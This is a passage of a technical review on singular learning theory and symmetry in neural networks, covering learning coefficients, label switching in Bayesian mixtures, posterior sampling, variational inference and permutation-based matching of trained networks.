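λ need not fall where branches of W₀ cross. For K = (ab)², the monomial rule gives the candidate ½ for both a and b, so λ = ½ and m = 2 at the origin. At any other point on the line a = 0, K is locally proportional to a², so λ is still ½ but m is 1.

Within the unit square, the region where ab < δ has area δ(1 + log 1/δ). For ε = 0.0001, δ = √ε = 0.01 and the area is 0.056, while the strip a < 0.01 has area 0.01. The crossing of the lines a = 0 and b = 0 adds a logarithmic factor but does not change the power of ε. A product of L weights, with K = (w₁w₂⋯w_L)², has λ = ½ and m = L for every L.

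### Higher-order flatness

If K grows like the fourth power of distance in some direction, then K < ε over a width proportional to ε^(1/4), so that direction contributes only ¼ to λ. Higher powers contribute less. Graziani gives the example of one unit with a power as its activation function, a(bx)ʳ, and a true function of zero. K is then proportional to a²b^(2r), so λ is the smaller of ½ and 1/(2r), which is 1/6 when r = 3. If the true function is any non-zero function that the unit can compute, λ is ½.

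The rank r of the Fisher information matrix at an optimal parameter limits how far λ can fall:

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026), Muta and Imaizumi prove the lower bound, to which each of the r directions with second-order growth contributes ½. Graziani derives the upper bound from a general inequality of Lin's. It reflects the fact that, once the first r coordinates have adjusted, K grows no faster than the fourth power in the other d − r directions. If the network has continuous symmetries, subtracting their dimensions from d tightens the upper bound.

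### The two-unit example

The model a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) has four parameters, so d/2 = 2. When the true function is tanh(x), W₀ consists of 12 lines. One unit outputs zero on eight of them, and the two units share the output on the other four. At the points of rank 2, the bounds above allow any value of λ from 1 to 3/2, so the rank alone does not determine λ.

At an ordinary point of an idle-unit line, the rank is 3 and only the direction along the line is flat. K is a sum of three squares in suitable coordinates, so λ = 3/2.

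At a crossing, let α be the idle unit's outgoing weight and β the change in its incoming weight. The working unit's two weights give the squared terms u² and v². Where both of the idle unit's weights are zero, as at (1, 1, 0, 0), K behaves like u² + v² + α²β². The first two terms each contribute ½ to the learning coefficient, and the last contributes ½ with multiplicity 2.

On a shared-output line, growth is second-order in two directions and fourth-order in one, so λ = ½ + ½ + ¼ = 5/4.

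At the remaining crossings, such as (1, 1, 0, 1), the idle unit has the same incoming weight as the working unit, and K behaves like u² + v² + α²β⁴. The last term contributes ¼ to the learning coefficient, the smaller of the candidate values ½ from α and ¼ from β.

| Point of W₀ | K in suitable coordinates | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle unit, ordinary point | u² + v² + s² | 3/2 | 1 |
| Idle unit blank, crossing | u² + v² + α²β² | 3/2 | 2 |
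| Shared output, ordinary point | u² + v² + q⁴ | 5/4 | 1 |
| Idle unit matches the working unit, crossing | u² + v² + α²β⁴ | 5/4 | 1 |

The whole model therefore has λ = 5/4 and m = 1. Its expected Bayesian error with 1,000 examples is about 0.00125, compared with 0.002 for a regular model with four parameters.

In the limit of large n, the posterior gives more weight to making the spare unit a copy than to switching it off. This advantage grows slowly, like n^(1/4), which is a factor of 10 at n = 10,000. The blank crossings have a logarithmic factor, which is about 9 at that sample size, so the constants that these exponents leave out could easily determine which region is larger. At n = 10⁸ the two factors are 100 and 18. Whether gradient descent has any such bias is a separate question, which *Math for AI safety* lists as a central open one.

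### A bound that works like a purchase

Kurumadani gives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer. In this bound, 2λ is at most the Fisher rank plus a count of independent terms that the spare units can add to the function. Each term has a degree, which is the lowest power of the spare units' incoming weights that appears in its coefficient. Terms are counted from the lowest degree up, as long as their degrees sum to no more than the number of incoming weights and the count doesn't exceed the number of outgoing weights. A fraction of a term can be counted if the whole term would exceed a limit. Kurumadani describes this as a shopping problem, with the degrees as prices, the number of incoming weights as the budget and the number of outgoing weights as the demand.

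In the two-unit example, the rank is 2 at the crossings. The one spare unit adds 1/k to the upper bound on 2λ, where k is the order of the first term in its power series that the rank doesn't already count. If the spare unit is blank, k = 1, because the power series of tanh has only odd terms and starts with the linear one, so 2λ ≤ 2 + 1 = 3. If the spare unit copies the working one, k = 2, so 2λ ≤ 2 + 1/2 = 2.5. Both bounds match the exact values.

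Now take one input, one output, 100 tanh units without biases, and a true function of zero. All 100 units are spare and the rank is zero. The budget is 100, the demand is 100, and the prices are 1, 3, 5, …, with one item at each price. Since

1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19 = 100,

the budget buys exactly ten items, and λ ≤ 5. The network has 200 parameters, so d/2 would be 100.

An argument that Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, uses shows where the prices come from. Restrict all 100 incoming weights to size about δ, which leaves a fraction δ¹⁰⁰ of the volume. The coefficient of xᵖ in the output is then about δᵖ times a combination of the outgoing weights. If δᵖ is below √ε, the coefficient is already small enough. Otherwise the outgoing weights must satisfy one linear condition to within √ε/δᵖ, which reduces the volume by that factor.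 Choose δ = ε^(1/40). The powers 1, 3, …, 19 then need a condition, while 21 and above do not. The remaining volume is

δ¹⁰⁰ · (√ε)¹⁰ / δ^(1+3+…+19) = ε⁵.

The volume lost by shrinking the incoming weights exactly cancels the relief it brings to the ten conditions, and λ is at most 5.

This value is also exact. Watanabe quotes the formula that Aoyagi and Watanabe proved in 2005 for h units,

λ = (h + s² + s)/(4s + 2), where s is the integer part of √h.

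λ is 5 for 100 units and about 5.65 for 128. When the number of units h is large, λ is about ½√h, so quadrupling h only about doubles λ.

Watanabe compares this with freezing the incoming weights at random values and training only the outgoing ones. That model is regular and has λ = 50. When the true function is zero, training twice as many parameters therefore reduces the expected Bayesian error by a factor of ten. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the error is about 500,000/n with the incoming weights frozen and at most 13,737/n with all the weights trained. The zero function is the most favourable case because every unit is redundant, so these ratios are a poor guide to targets that need most of the units.

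Kurumadani's bound also shows when copying is better than blanking. With one input and one output, giving all the spare tanh units the incoming weight of one working unit yields a lower bound than blanking them if there are at most eight spare units. With nine, the two bounds tie, because 1 + 3 + 5 (for blank units) and 2 + 3 + 4 (for copies) both equal 9. With ten or more, blanking gives the lower bound. The sum for copies starts with a larger term, but its terms grow by 1 instead of 2, so more of them eventually fit within the number of spare units, which raises the bound.

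### Where the bound is too high

The bound is exact if the spare units' terms remain independent, in a sense that Kurumadani specifies, for every non-zero choice of their incoming weights. One spare unit with one input always meets this condition. With two or more spare units, the condition fails when two incoming weights are equal. Even then, for tanh units with one input, the smaller of the two bounds equals the known value of λ.

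Consider a square linear network f(x) = ABx, where A and B are D × D matrices, D is at least 2, and the true function is zero. Setting A = 0 gives the true function and fixes D² parameters, so the learning coefficient is at most D²/2. Aoyagi and Watanabe showed that the exact value is lower, at 3D²/8 for even D and (3D² + 1)/8 for odd D.

A count of dimensions explains the gap. Suppose that B has rank k. This imposes (D − k)² conditions on B, and AB = 0 then imposes Dk conditions on A. The total,

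(D − k)² + Dk,

is D² for k = 0 and for k = D, but only ¾D² for k = D/2. The optimal set therefore has a larger branch on which both matrices have half rank, and at its ordinary points λ is half the number of conditions, 3D²/8. This branch passes through the origin, so λ cannot be larger there. Kurumadani's argument follows only directions in which B has full rank, and it misses the compromise.

### Deep linear networks and ReLU networks

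Aoyagi gives exact values of λ and m for linear networks of any depth. The table applies the formula to networks without biases in which every layer has width 10.

| Weight matrices | Weights | λ, true function zero | m, true function zero | λ, true map of full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 37.5 | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 300 | 33.5 | 3 | 50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 27.5 | 1 | 50 |

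When the true map has full rank, the only redundancy is the change of basis between layers. Each extra layer adds 100 weights and 100 symmetry dimensions, and λ stays the same, as the last column shows. When the true function is zero, extra layers lower λ. Aoyagi presents this decrease as one theoretical reason deep linear networks are effective, but the decrease depends on the target.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi divides the units into groups and treats each group as a small linear network, with the bias as an additional input. A single necessary unit with two inputs counts as a network with widths 3, 1 and 1 and rank 1, which has λ = 3/2. Three such units give 9/2, and an output bias, which Aoyagi's model omits, adds ½. The 2-3-1 network therefore has λ = 5, the same value obtained by counting rescaling directions.

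### Targets that no smaller network computes

The low values of λ above require a true function that a smaller network can compute exactly, and real data almost never come from such a function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that the theory still applies when the model does not contain the true distribution, provided that the log-likelihood ratio has relatively finite variance. One then measures K from its minimum instead of from zero. Even so, the best parameters need not be singular. If the best approximation to a complicated target uses every tanh unit, K will usually be bowl-shaped around those parameters, giving λ = d/2.

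Watanabe and Amari argue in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine* that the truth often lies close to a singularity without lying on it, and that a finite sample is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

The two-unit network provides a test. Let the inputs be uniform between −2 and 2, and let the truth be

½ tanh(1.1x) + ½ tanh(0.9x).

This function needs both units, so W₀ has eight isolated points and λ is 2. Now consider the networks with outgoing weights ½ and incoming weights 1 + q and 1 − q. For these,

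K ≈ 0.036(q² − 0.01)².

With 10,000 examples, K is below 1/n for all q between about −0.25 and 0.25, including q = 0, where the units are copies. If the truth were exactly tanh(x), the interval would be almost the same, from −0.23 to 0.23. The interval splits in two only at about 280,000 examples. With 10⁸ examples, two narrow intervals remain around 0.1 and −0.1, with a total width of about 0.01, and the regular value λ = 2 begins to describe the volume.

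So the reply holds in this example, up to a sample size that depends on how close the singularity is. But a nearby singularity does not always reduce the error. *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities* (2003), also by Watanabe and Amari, studies true distributions whose distance from the singular set is proportional to 1/n. If the parameter from the inputs to the hidden units has more than three dimensions, the Bayesian error is smaller than in the corresponding regular model for every such distribution, but with three or fewer dimensions it is larger for some of them.

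The same reasoning applies to singularities that are further away. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* explains that, at finite n, the posterior can concentrate around parameters that are not optimal if their λ is low enough. Suppose one region has K = 0.001 and λ = 5, and another has K = 0 and λ = 20. Ignoring constants, the first has the lower free energy as long as 0.001n < 15 log n, which holds up to about 180,000 examples. After that, the posterior moves to the second region. Watanabe expects such jumps between singularities in wide networks too and regards them as characteristic of models that learn their own features. The argument shows that these jumps can occur, but not that a large network trained on real data has singularities near enough, and with low enough λ, to control its posterior.

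### Degeneracy at realistic sample sizes

Dmitry Vaintrob's forum post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* raises a different objection, that even when the truth lies exactly on a singularity, a network may need an enormous sample before λ describes it.

The example has one Gaussian input, 128 tanh units without biases, and a true function of zero. Vaintrob expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal for Gaussian inputs, so K is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. For tanh, these squares shrink exponentially in the square root of the polynomial's degree. With n data points, a coefficient whose square is much smaller than 1/n has no effect on the posterior, so only on the order of (log n)² coefficients matter. These coefficients limit how many directions the data can constrain.

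Vaintrob concludes that the effective value of λ at sample size n grows roughly like (log n)² and levels off only when it reaches the true λ. A sampling experiment agreed with this growth rate, although according to the post such measurements are unreliable at low values of K. On this account, the network is even more degenerate at realistic sample sizes than its exact singularity implies, because many directions are nearly but not exactly flat.

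The post originally gave the true λ as 64. In the comments, Vaintrob accepted a correction from readers, including Watanabe, but maintained that the main argument survives. The exact formula gives 5.65. If the effective value grows like (log n)², reaching 5.65 instead of 64 requires a log n 3.4 times smaller, which would reduce a sample of 10³⁰ examples to about 10⁹.

The qualitative point still holds for this kind of network. Since λ grows like √h, where h is the width, the required log n grows like h^(1/4). The required sample size n therefore grows faster than any power of h, though much more slowly than exponentially in h.

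Gerraty, who works on singular learning theory, replied that the argument depends on λ growing with width, which it does not always do. In a linear network with ten inputs, ten outputs and a true function of zero, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 50 for every hidden width of 20 or more. The sample size needed to observe it then does not have to grow with the width. Gerraty expects the same for some ReLU networks. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks.

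Both sides accept that the volume of low-loss parameters at a given n is the relevant quantity for Bayesian learning, but they disagree about what produces it. For tanh networks of moderate width, Vaintrob's example is good evidence that an estimate of λ at a realistic sample size can mostly reflect coefficients too small to detect from the data. Such an estimate would not measure the number of exact redundancies, even in a network that has many of them.

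## Label switching and repeated modes in Bayesian posteriors

Exchanging hidden units repeats every peak, or mode, of the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over parameters that combines the prior with the data. The exchange does not change the learning coefficient λ, but averaging a parameter over the repeated modes can give a meaningless answer. Statisticians know this problem from mixture models, where they call it label switching.

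### Two groups with the same posterior

Suppose that data come from two normally distributed groups, and nobody recorded which observation belongs to which group. If θ is the share of the first group, an observation y has density

θ N(y; μ₁, σ²) + (1 − θ) N(y; μ₂, σ²).

Replacing (θ, μ₁, μ₂) by (1 − θ, μ₂, μ₁) only reorders the sum. *Label switching in mixture models*, a page from the guide to the Stan statistics software, gives the same identity for the posterior. This identity holds if the prior treats both groups alike, and it implies that μ₁ and μ₂ have identical posterior distributions.

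Let θ = ½ and σ = 1, and suppose the data place the group means close to −2 and 2. The posterior then has two equal modes, near (−2, 2) and (2, −2), and the posterior mean of both μ₁ and μ₂ is 0. Substituting these posterior means into the mixture formula gives a single normal distribution with density 0.399 at zero. The real mixture has density 0.054 there, so the substitution puts the peak where data are scarce.

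Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, show the same effect in the heights of 454 plants of two types. The raw posterior means of the two groups were 13.824 and 13.819 cm, with variances of 3.77 and 3.66. After they made the labels consistent, the means were 13.747 and 13.897 cm and the variances were 4.69 and 3.08. The estimated share of the first group rose from 0.519 to 0.804.

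In a mixture with k components, each mode has k! copies, or 24 for four components and 720 for six. Some modes do not come from symmetry. In *Bayesian Modelling and Inference on Mixtures of Distributions*, Marin, Mengersen and Robert fix the weights of a two-component mixture at 0.7 and 0.3, so that swapping the components changes the density. The likelihood of 500 simulated points still has a second, spurious peak, and three of five runs of a standard fitting algorithm ended at that peak.

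### Putting the components in order

Requiring μ₁ < μ₂ < … < μₖ fixes the labels, much as sorting by bias picks one representative of a tanh network. One can also sample without the constraint and sort each draw afterwards, but the results depend on which parameter one sorts by. Celeux, Hurn and Robert (2000) tested this in *Computational and Inferential Difficulties with Mixture Posterior Distributions* by simulating 500 points from three normal components and sorting the same posterior draws in three ways. Marin and colleagues reproduce the test.

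| Quantity used for sorting | Estimated means, smallest first |
|---|---|
| Share | −0.55, 0.32, 2.28 |
| Mean | −1.10, 0.83, 2.33 |
| Standard deviation | 0.08, 0.38, 1.59 |
| (True values) | −0.95, 1.10, 2.40 |

Only sorting by mean gives a density close to the truth. The other two estimates each miss one of the true density's three peaks. If two components have similar shares, the order of their sampled shares changes between draws, so sorting by share gives the same label to different components. The boundary of the ordered region then cuts through a posterior mode, and the region contains part of that mode and part of another.

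Sorting by mean also fails when the means are close. Jasra and colleagues fitted six components to the velocities of 82 galaxies. A relabelling algorithm estimated the means of two components at 22.71 and 22.86 thousand km/s, while sorting by mean gave 22.21 and 25.62. Sorting always assigns the larger draw to the later label, whichever component it came from, which pushes the estimates apart.

Ordering the parameters also changes their priors. If 19 means have independent standard normal priors, ordering them gives the largest a prior centred near 1.84 instead of zero.

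### Relabelling by a loss function

Matthew Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, proposed choosing the labels of each draw to agree with the other draws. The version that Jasra and colleagues use works as follows:

1. For each posterior draw, compute the probability that each observation belongs to each component.
2. Average these tables over all draws, using the current labels.
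3. Permute the labels of each draw to bring its table as close as possible to the average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

For example, if the average table gives an observation a 90% chance of belonging to component 1 and a new draw gives it 10%, that observation is evidence for swapping the draw's labels.

One dataset contained measurements of 1,000 crabs thought to include two subspecies. The raw posterior draws gave every crab a probability close to ½ of belonging to either group. Relabelling the draws separated the groups clearly and produced the ordering μ₁ < μ₂ without an ordering constraint.

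Jasra and colleagues infer from this that relabelling is a constraint, determined by the data and the loss function, and that it changes the statistical model just as sorting does. A different loss can give different labels, and the algorithm may stop at a local optimum, so it needs several starting points. Papastamoulis's (2015) *label.switching* package provides eight relabelling algorithms so that users can compare them. The objection matters little in practice when groups are well separated, since Stephens found that different algorithms usually agree if symmetry is the only cause of the repeated modes. It is serious when groups overlap, because the meaning of "component 1" then depends entirely on the algorithm used to define it.

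### Summaries that ignore labels

Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2015), in *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units*, point out that relabelling is unnecessary if the quantity of interest does not depend on the labels. Examples are the predicted density of a new observation and the probability that two given observations belong to the same group. To choose a single clustering, one can assign a loss of 1 to each pair of observations wrongly joined or separated, then minimise the expected total loss.

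This leaves the model unchanged, but it requires a separate loss function for each question, and the minimisation can be slow. To ask about a particular component, one must also specify how to recognise it. Jasra and colleagues therefore use label-invariant losses when they want a single answer, such as a clustering, and relabelling when they want many component-specific estimates.

### Must a sampler switch labels?

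Most of these methods start from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws parameters from the posterior through a long sequence of random moves. Because the posterior has k! copies of each mode, a sampler that stays near one copy has not explored the whole posterior, though statisticians disagree about whether this matters.

Jasra and colleagues believe a sampler must at least visit every labelling before it can be said to have converged. They simulated 100 points from four equal groups with means −3, 0, 3 and 6. A Gibbs sampler, which updates one group of unknowns at a time, found the four means but visited only one of the 24 modes in 150,000 iterations. A tempered sampler, which temporarily flattens the posterior to cross between modes, visited 22.

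Celeux and colleagues also criticise samplers that stay near one mode, and they designed a tempered method to reach the others. Yet they call visiting all k! copies "redundant" from a statistical viewpoint. Randomly permuting the labels of the draws afterwards produces the same copies. Because the posterior is the same for every labelling, a sampler can also include such a permutation as a move and always accept it.

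Label switching does not prove adequate mixing, although *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) says it does. A sampler that randomly permutes the labels switches constantly but may still never find a different explanation of the data. Without these permutations, a failure to switch shows that the sampler cannot cross regions of low probability, so it may miss an important mode on the other side. In the crab data, a sampler with a fixed number of components missed a mode that no relabelling could have produced. Jasra and colleagues reached it only with a sampler that could add and remove components. A sampler that never switches may still give correct predictions, but its user has little evidence that it does.

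### Mixtures with too many components

If the true distribution has fewer components than the model, the spare components behave like redundant tanh units. A spare component can have share zero, which leaves its other parameters free, or it can copy a real component and split that component's share. In *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, Rousseau and Mengersen (2011) proved that the prior on the shares determines which of these cases the posterior concentrates on.

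Suppose that this prior is proportional to p^(α−1) for each share p, and that each component has q further parameters, such as its mean and variance. With n observations, the two configurations have the following costs:

- **Emptying.** The spare share must be no larger than about n^(−1/2). The prior gives this range a probability proportional to n^(−α/2).
- **Merging.** The spare component's parameters may differ from those it copies by about n^(−1/4) in each of q directions. This range has a probability proportional to n^(−q/4).

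Emptying therefore dominates if α < q/2 and merging if α > q/2. The tolerance is wider for merging because moving two copies apart in opposite directions has no first-order effect, which also explains the fourth-power direction in the two-unit tanh network.

Rousseau and Mengersen's simulations fitted two components to samples of 100 to 5,000 points from a single normal distribution, with α = 1. When only the means were unknown, so that q = 1, both components moved towards the true distribution, but their shares stayed unstable even in large samples. In two dimensions, with unknown means and variances, one component was effectively empty. In one dimension, with unknown means and variances, α equals q/2. The theorem does not cover this case, and the results varied from sample to sample.

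Rousseau and Mengersen recommend a small α, because an empty component is easier to interpret than two partial copies. *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning* (2024) shows that estimating α from the data also gives a small value in an overfitted mixture. The estimate shrinks to zero at a rate of at most about log log n / log n, so it eventually falls below any fixed threshold. Relabelling is awkward with either empty or merged components, because the data barely constrain an empty component's parameters and two merged components have no stable difference to tell them apart.

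The same threshold appears in the network a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) when the true function is tanh(x). If the prior density of each outgoing weight behaves like |a|^(α−1) near zero, switching one unit off gives λ = 1 + α/2, while making it a copy of the other gives λ = 5/4. Switching off therefore has the smaller λ, and is favoured by the posterior, when α < ½, which is the threshold q/2 for q = 1 incoming weight. A Gaussian prior has α = 1, so the posterior favours copying.

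### Which symmetries a prior keeps

A change of weights that preserves the function also preserves the likelihood, so it preserves the posterior density only if it preserves the prior density. The usual prior for a neural network gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean zero, and the same variance for all weights of the same kind in a layer. Its density depends on sums of squares, so permutations of hidden units and sign flips of tanh units leave it unchanged, but sign flips of logistic units do not. For two consecutive linear maps, with one variance for each map, rotations and reflections of the intermediate units preserve the prior density, but no other changes of basis do.

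In a tanh network, flipping a hidden unit reverses the signs of its weights and bias without changing the posterior density, so the posterior mean of each is exactly zero, whatever the data. A network built from the posterior means therefore outputs a constant.

A Gaussian prior breaks the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units. For example, the units (2, 1, −1) and (0.5, 4, −4) are equivalent, but their sums of squares are 6 and 32.25, so a standard normal prior gives the first about 500,000 times the density of the second. More data does not sharpen the posterior along a curve of equivalent units, because the likelihood is constant there. Without a prior that falls off at extreme scales, the posterior could not be normalized.

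### Predictions need only one copy

A Bayesian prediction averages the network's output distribution over the posterior. It does not average the weights. Split the parameter space of a tanh network into N = 2ʰ·h! regions that exchanges and flips carry into one another. The output distribution and the posterior density are the same at matching points of every region, so

∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|data) dw = N ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|data) dw,

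where the integral on the right covers only one region. The boundaries between the regions have zero volume and do not affect the result.

*Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to make sampling more practical. A layer of 128 tanh units has about 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴ copies of a typical parameter, far more than any sampler could visit, but a sampler only needs to find the modes with different functions. Wiese and colleagues recommend running many short chains in parallel, and derive an upper bound on the number needed to find all of these modes. For example, if each chain has a 10% chance of ending in a particular functional mode, 44 independent chains have a 99% chance of finding it, however many copies it has.

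They report better predictions than standard MCMC and than methods that approximate the posterior around particular modes. The theory excludes ReLU networks, whose rescalings form a continuous family. If short chains cannot cross between modes, the number that end in a mode depends on where they started as well as on how probable the mode is, and symmetry does not correct this.

The chains do not have to stay in one region. Wiese and colleagues remove the symmetries after sampling, and only to make the posterior easier to interpret. They cite earlier work in which symmetric modes slowed MCMC by using up computation, but a draw from one symmetric copy of a mode is as useful for prediction as a draw from another. The copies slow sampling only if the sampler must cross low-probability regions to move between them, or if the user waits for the individual weights to converge. Checking convergence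 on the network's outputs avoids the second problem, and in large experiments that Wiese and colleagues cite, chains mixed better in the outputs than in the weights.

An ordering constraint is also harmless here because every ordered region contains the same distribution over functions. If the constraint cuts through a mode, it distorts averages of labelled weights but leaves that distribution unchanged.

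### Counting the copies in the model evidence

The number of copies does matter when comparing architectures. The evidence for an architecture, whose negative logarithm is the free energy, includes the contribution of every copy. In the early 1990s, David MacKay estimated it by Laplace's method, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior around one mode w*:

p(data|w*) p(w*) (2π)^(P/2) / √det H.

Here P is the number of weights and biases, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at w*. The formula gives the volume under one peak. For a tanh layer of h units, MacKay's correction multiplies that volume by 2ʰ·h!, which adds log(2ʰ·h!) to the log evidence.

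For 10 units the correction is 22.0, and for 11 it is 25.1. Leaving it out would bias the comparison against the wider network by a factor of 22. Going from h to h + 1 units adds log(2h + 2) to the correction, so the bias from each added unit grows slowly with width.

The correction assumes the copies are separate. If two units are nearly identical, or one unit's weights are close to zero, the peaks overlap and the full factor counts some of the volume twice. If a unit is exactly redundant, the likelihood has flat directions, so the Gaussian approximation also becomes unreliable. An estimate that already integrates over the whole parameter space needs no correction.

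Mixtures raise the same issue with methods that recover the evidence from an estimate of the posterior density at one point. If a Gibbs sampler stayed in one of 24 modes, the estimated density is 24 times too high, and the log evidence is too low by log 24 ≈ 3.2. If the sampler visited all 24 equally often, no correction is needed. If it visited only a few, and unevenly, the right correction factor is unclear. The random permutation move helps because it makes the visits equal.

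### How symmetry misleads variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It fits a simple distribution q to the posterior by maximising a lower bound on the log evidence. The gap between the bound and the log evidence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior. The most common choice for q, called mean-field, gives each weight an independent normal distribution.

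*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) compares such a q with a symmetrised version that averages q over all equivalent copies. Under their conditions, both fit the data equally well on average, but the symmetrised version has a higher bound. The difference between the two bounds, which they call the invariance gap, is the divergence from q to its symmetrised version.

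For N copies that do not overlap, the gap is log N, or about 585 for 128 tanh units. This penalty disappears if q spreads out until it is symmetric itself, as it is when q equals the prior. Because the penalty varies with q, it biases the optimisation towards fitting the data less well, which a constant penalty would not do.

Kurle and colleagues measured the effect in a linear model whose output is the average of K weights plus noise. Only the average affects the output, so K − 1 directions are free. They scaled the prior so that the average has prior variance 1 for every K, and used ten identical observations with noise variance about 0.059. Their formulas give the following posterior variances for the average.

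| K | Exact posterior | Best mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |
| 10 | 0.0058 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.0058 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.0058 | 0.85 |

In the exact posterior, each weight is very uncertain, but the errors cancel in the average. Independent distributions cannot represent this cancellation, so they can make the average precise only by making every weight precise, and the penalty for this grows in proportion to K − 1. At K = 84, the invariance gap at the correct answer reaches 172, which exceeds the maximum of 171 that fitting these ten observations could gain over the prior, so the optimisation cannot converge there.

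In this model only the variance collapses to the prior, because the best mean-field approximation to a Gaussian posterior keeps the exact mean. Kurle and colleagues describe the result more broadly as a collapse to the prior. They also show that a mean-field distribution with the right variances would predict correctly, so the fault lies in the objective that selects q.

The step from this model to neural networks is less secure. Kurle and colleagues observe that a unit's value at one data point stays the same if its incoming weights change in a direction perpendicular to its input. This invariance depends on the data, and other data points generally break it, so it is not a symmetry of the function. They support their conclusion by citing a theorem by Coker and colleagues that wide mean-field networks with odd activation functions revert to the prior's predictions. But they had no efficient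 way to compute the gap for a network, and their results do not establish how much of the poor fit of real variational networks comes from symmetry.

### Removing symmetries from network posteriors

Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, warn that permutations and rescalings may add local minima "with no diversity". These minima look distinct in weight space but make the same predictions, so counting them as separate modes overstates the model's uncertainty. The paper also attributes the low-loss paths between trained networks primarily to these symmetries, even though the function changes along the paths.

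*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) lists proposed remedies, including sorting the biases, giving each parameter its own offset, and averaging a model over its symmetric copies. It cites Laurent and colleagues for using regularisation to remove scaling symmetries. In networks with one hidden layer, weight decay removes these symmetries by favouring balanced units, but permutation symmetries remain.

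Some of these remedies change the Bayesian model. Sorting the biases or balancing the weights after sampling leaves every function unchanged, but fixed offsets combined with a prior centred at zero make some copies more probable than others, which generally changes the prior over functions and hence the predictions. Restricting a sampler to balanced weights has a similar effect unless the sampler also accounts for the prior probability of each rescaling curve. Averaging over copies keeps the symmetry, but for 128 tanh units the full average has 10²⁵⁴ terms, so in practice only a small sample of them can be used. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* also cites samplers from 2024 to 2026 that handle larger datasets and parameter spaces, but notes that few studies connect symmetry and overparametrisation to the shape of the posterior.

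## Comparing trained networks once symmetries are removed

Two networks trained separately on the same task usually perform about equally well, but the network halfway between them in weight space often performs badly. One reason is that their units come out in different orders. For example, take two tanh networks with output bias 0.5:

- Network A has units (2, 1, 1) and (−1, 3, −2).
- Network B has units (−0.9, 3.1, −2.1) and (2.1, 0.9, 1.1).

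Network B is nearly a copy of network A with the hidden units exchanged. At x = −1, A outputs 1.50 and B outputs 1.81, but averaging their weights gives a network that outputs −0.58. If we exchange B's units before averaging, the averaged network outputs 1.65. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the difference between real trained networks disappears in this way.

### The single-basin conjecture

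The usual test follows the straight line between two parameters w and w′ and measures the loss barrier, which is the largest value of

L((1 − t)w + tw′) − (1 − t)L(w) − tL(w′), for t between 0 and 1.

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that permutations account for the barriers between most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on small random batches of data. In a wide enough network, one could permute the units of each solution so that no barrier remains between any two of them, and all these solutions would lie in a single low-loss basin. The conjecture leaves out the rescaling of ReLU units because SGD already tends to balance their weights.

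Entezari and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture only for wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. Their evidence for trained networks was indirect, because there were far too many permutations to search. In experiments with more than 3,000 networks, the barriers between separately trained networks resembled those between randomly permuted copies of a single trained network. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) pointed out that the same resemblance could occur if the solutions lay in several basins that no permutation could bring together. Testing the conjecture directly required a way to find good permutations.

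### Matching units by their weights

The fastest of the three methods in *Git Re-Basin* uses only the weights. It looks for the order of B's units that brings B closest to A. Permutations do not change the sum of squared weights, so this is the order that gives the largest inner product between the two lists of weights. The method works on one hidden layer at a time:

1. Start with B's units in their existing order.
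2. Pick a hidden layer. Give each pair of units, one from A and one from B, a score equal to the inner product of their incoming weights plus that of their outgoing weights, using the current order of the neighbouring layers.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder B's units accordingly.
4. Do the same for the other layers, and repeat until nothing changes.

Step 3 is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. In the example above, keeping B's units in order scores −0.8 − 1.6 = −2.4, while swapping them scores 6.2 + 14.4 = 20.6. A single assignment gives the best permutation for a network with one hidden layer. With two or more, the best permutation for one layer depends on those chosen for other layers, and Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard. Their method can therefore stop at a combination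 that is not the best.

Matching took three seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it removed the barrier completely. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, ResNets (convolutional networks with skip connections) of ordinary width still had a barrier after matching, but the barrier fell to zero as the networks became wider. For a larger ResNet on the ImageNet photograph collection, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

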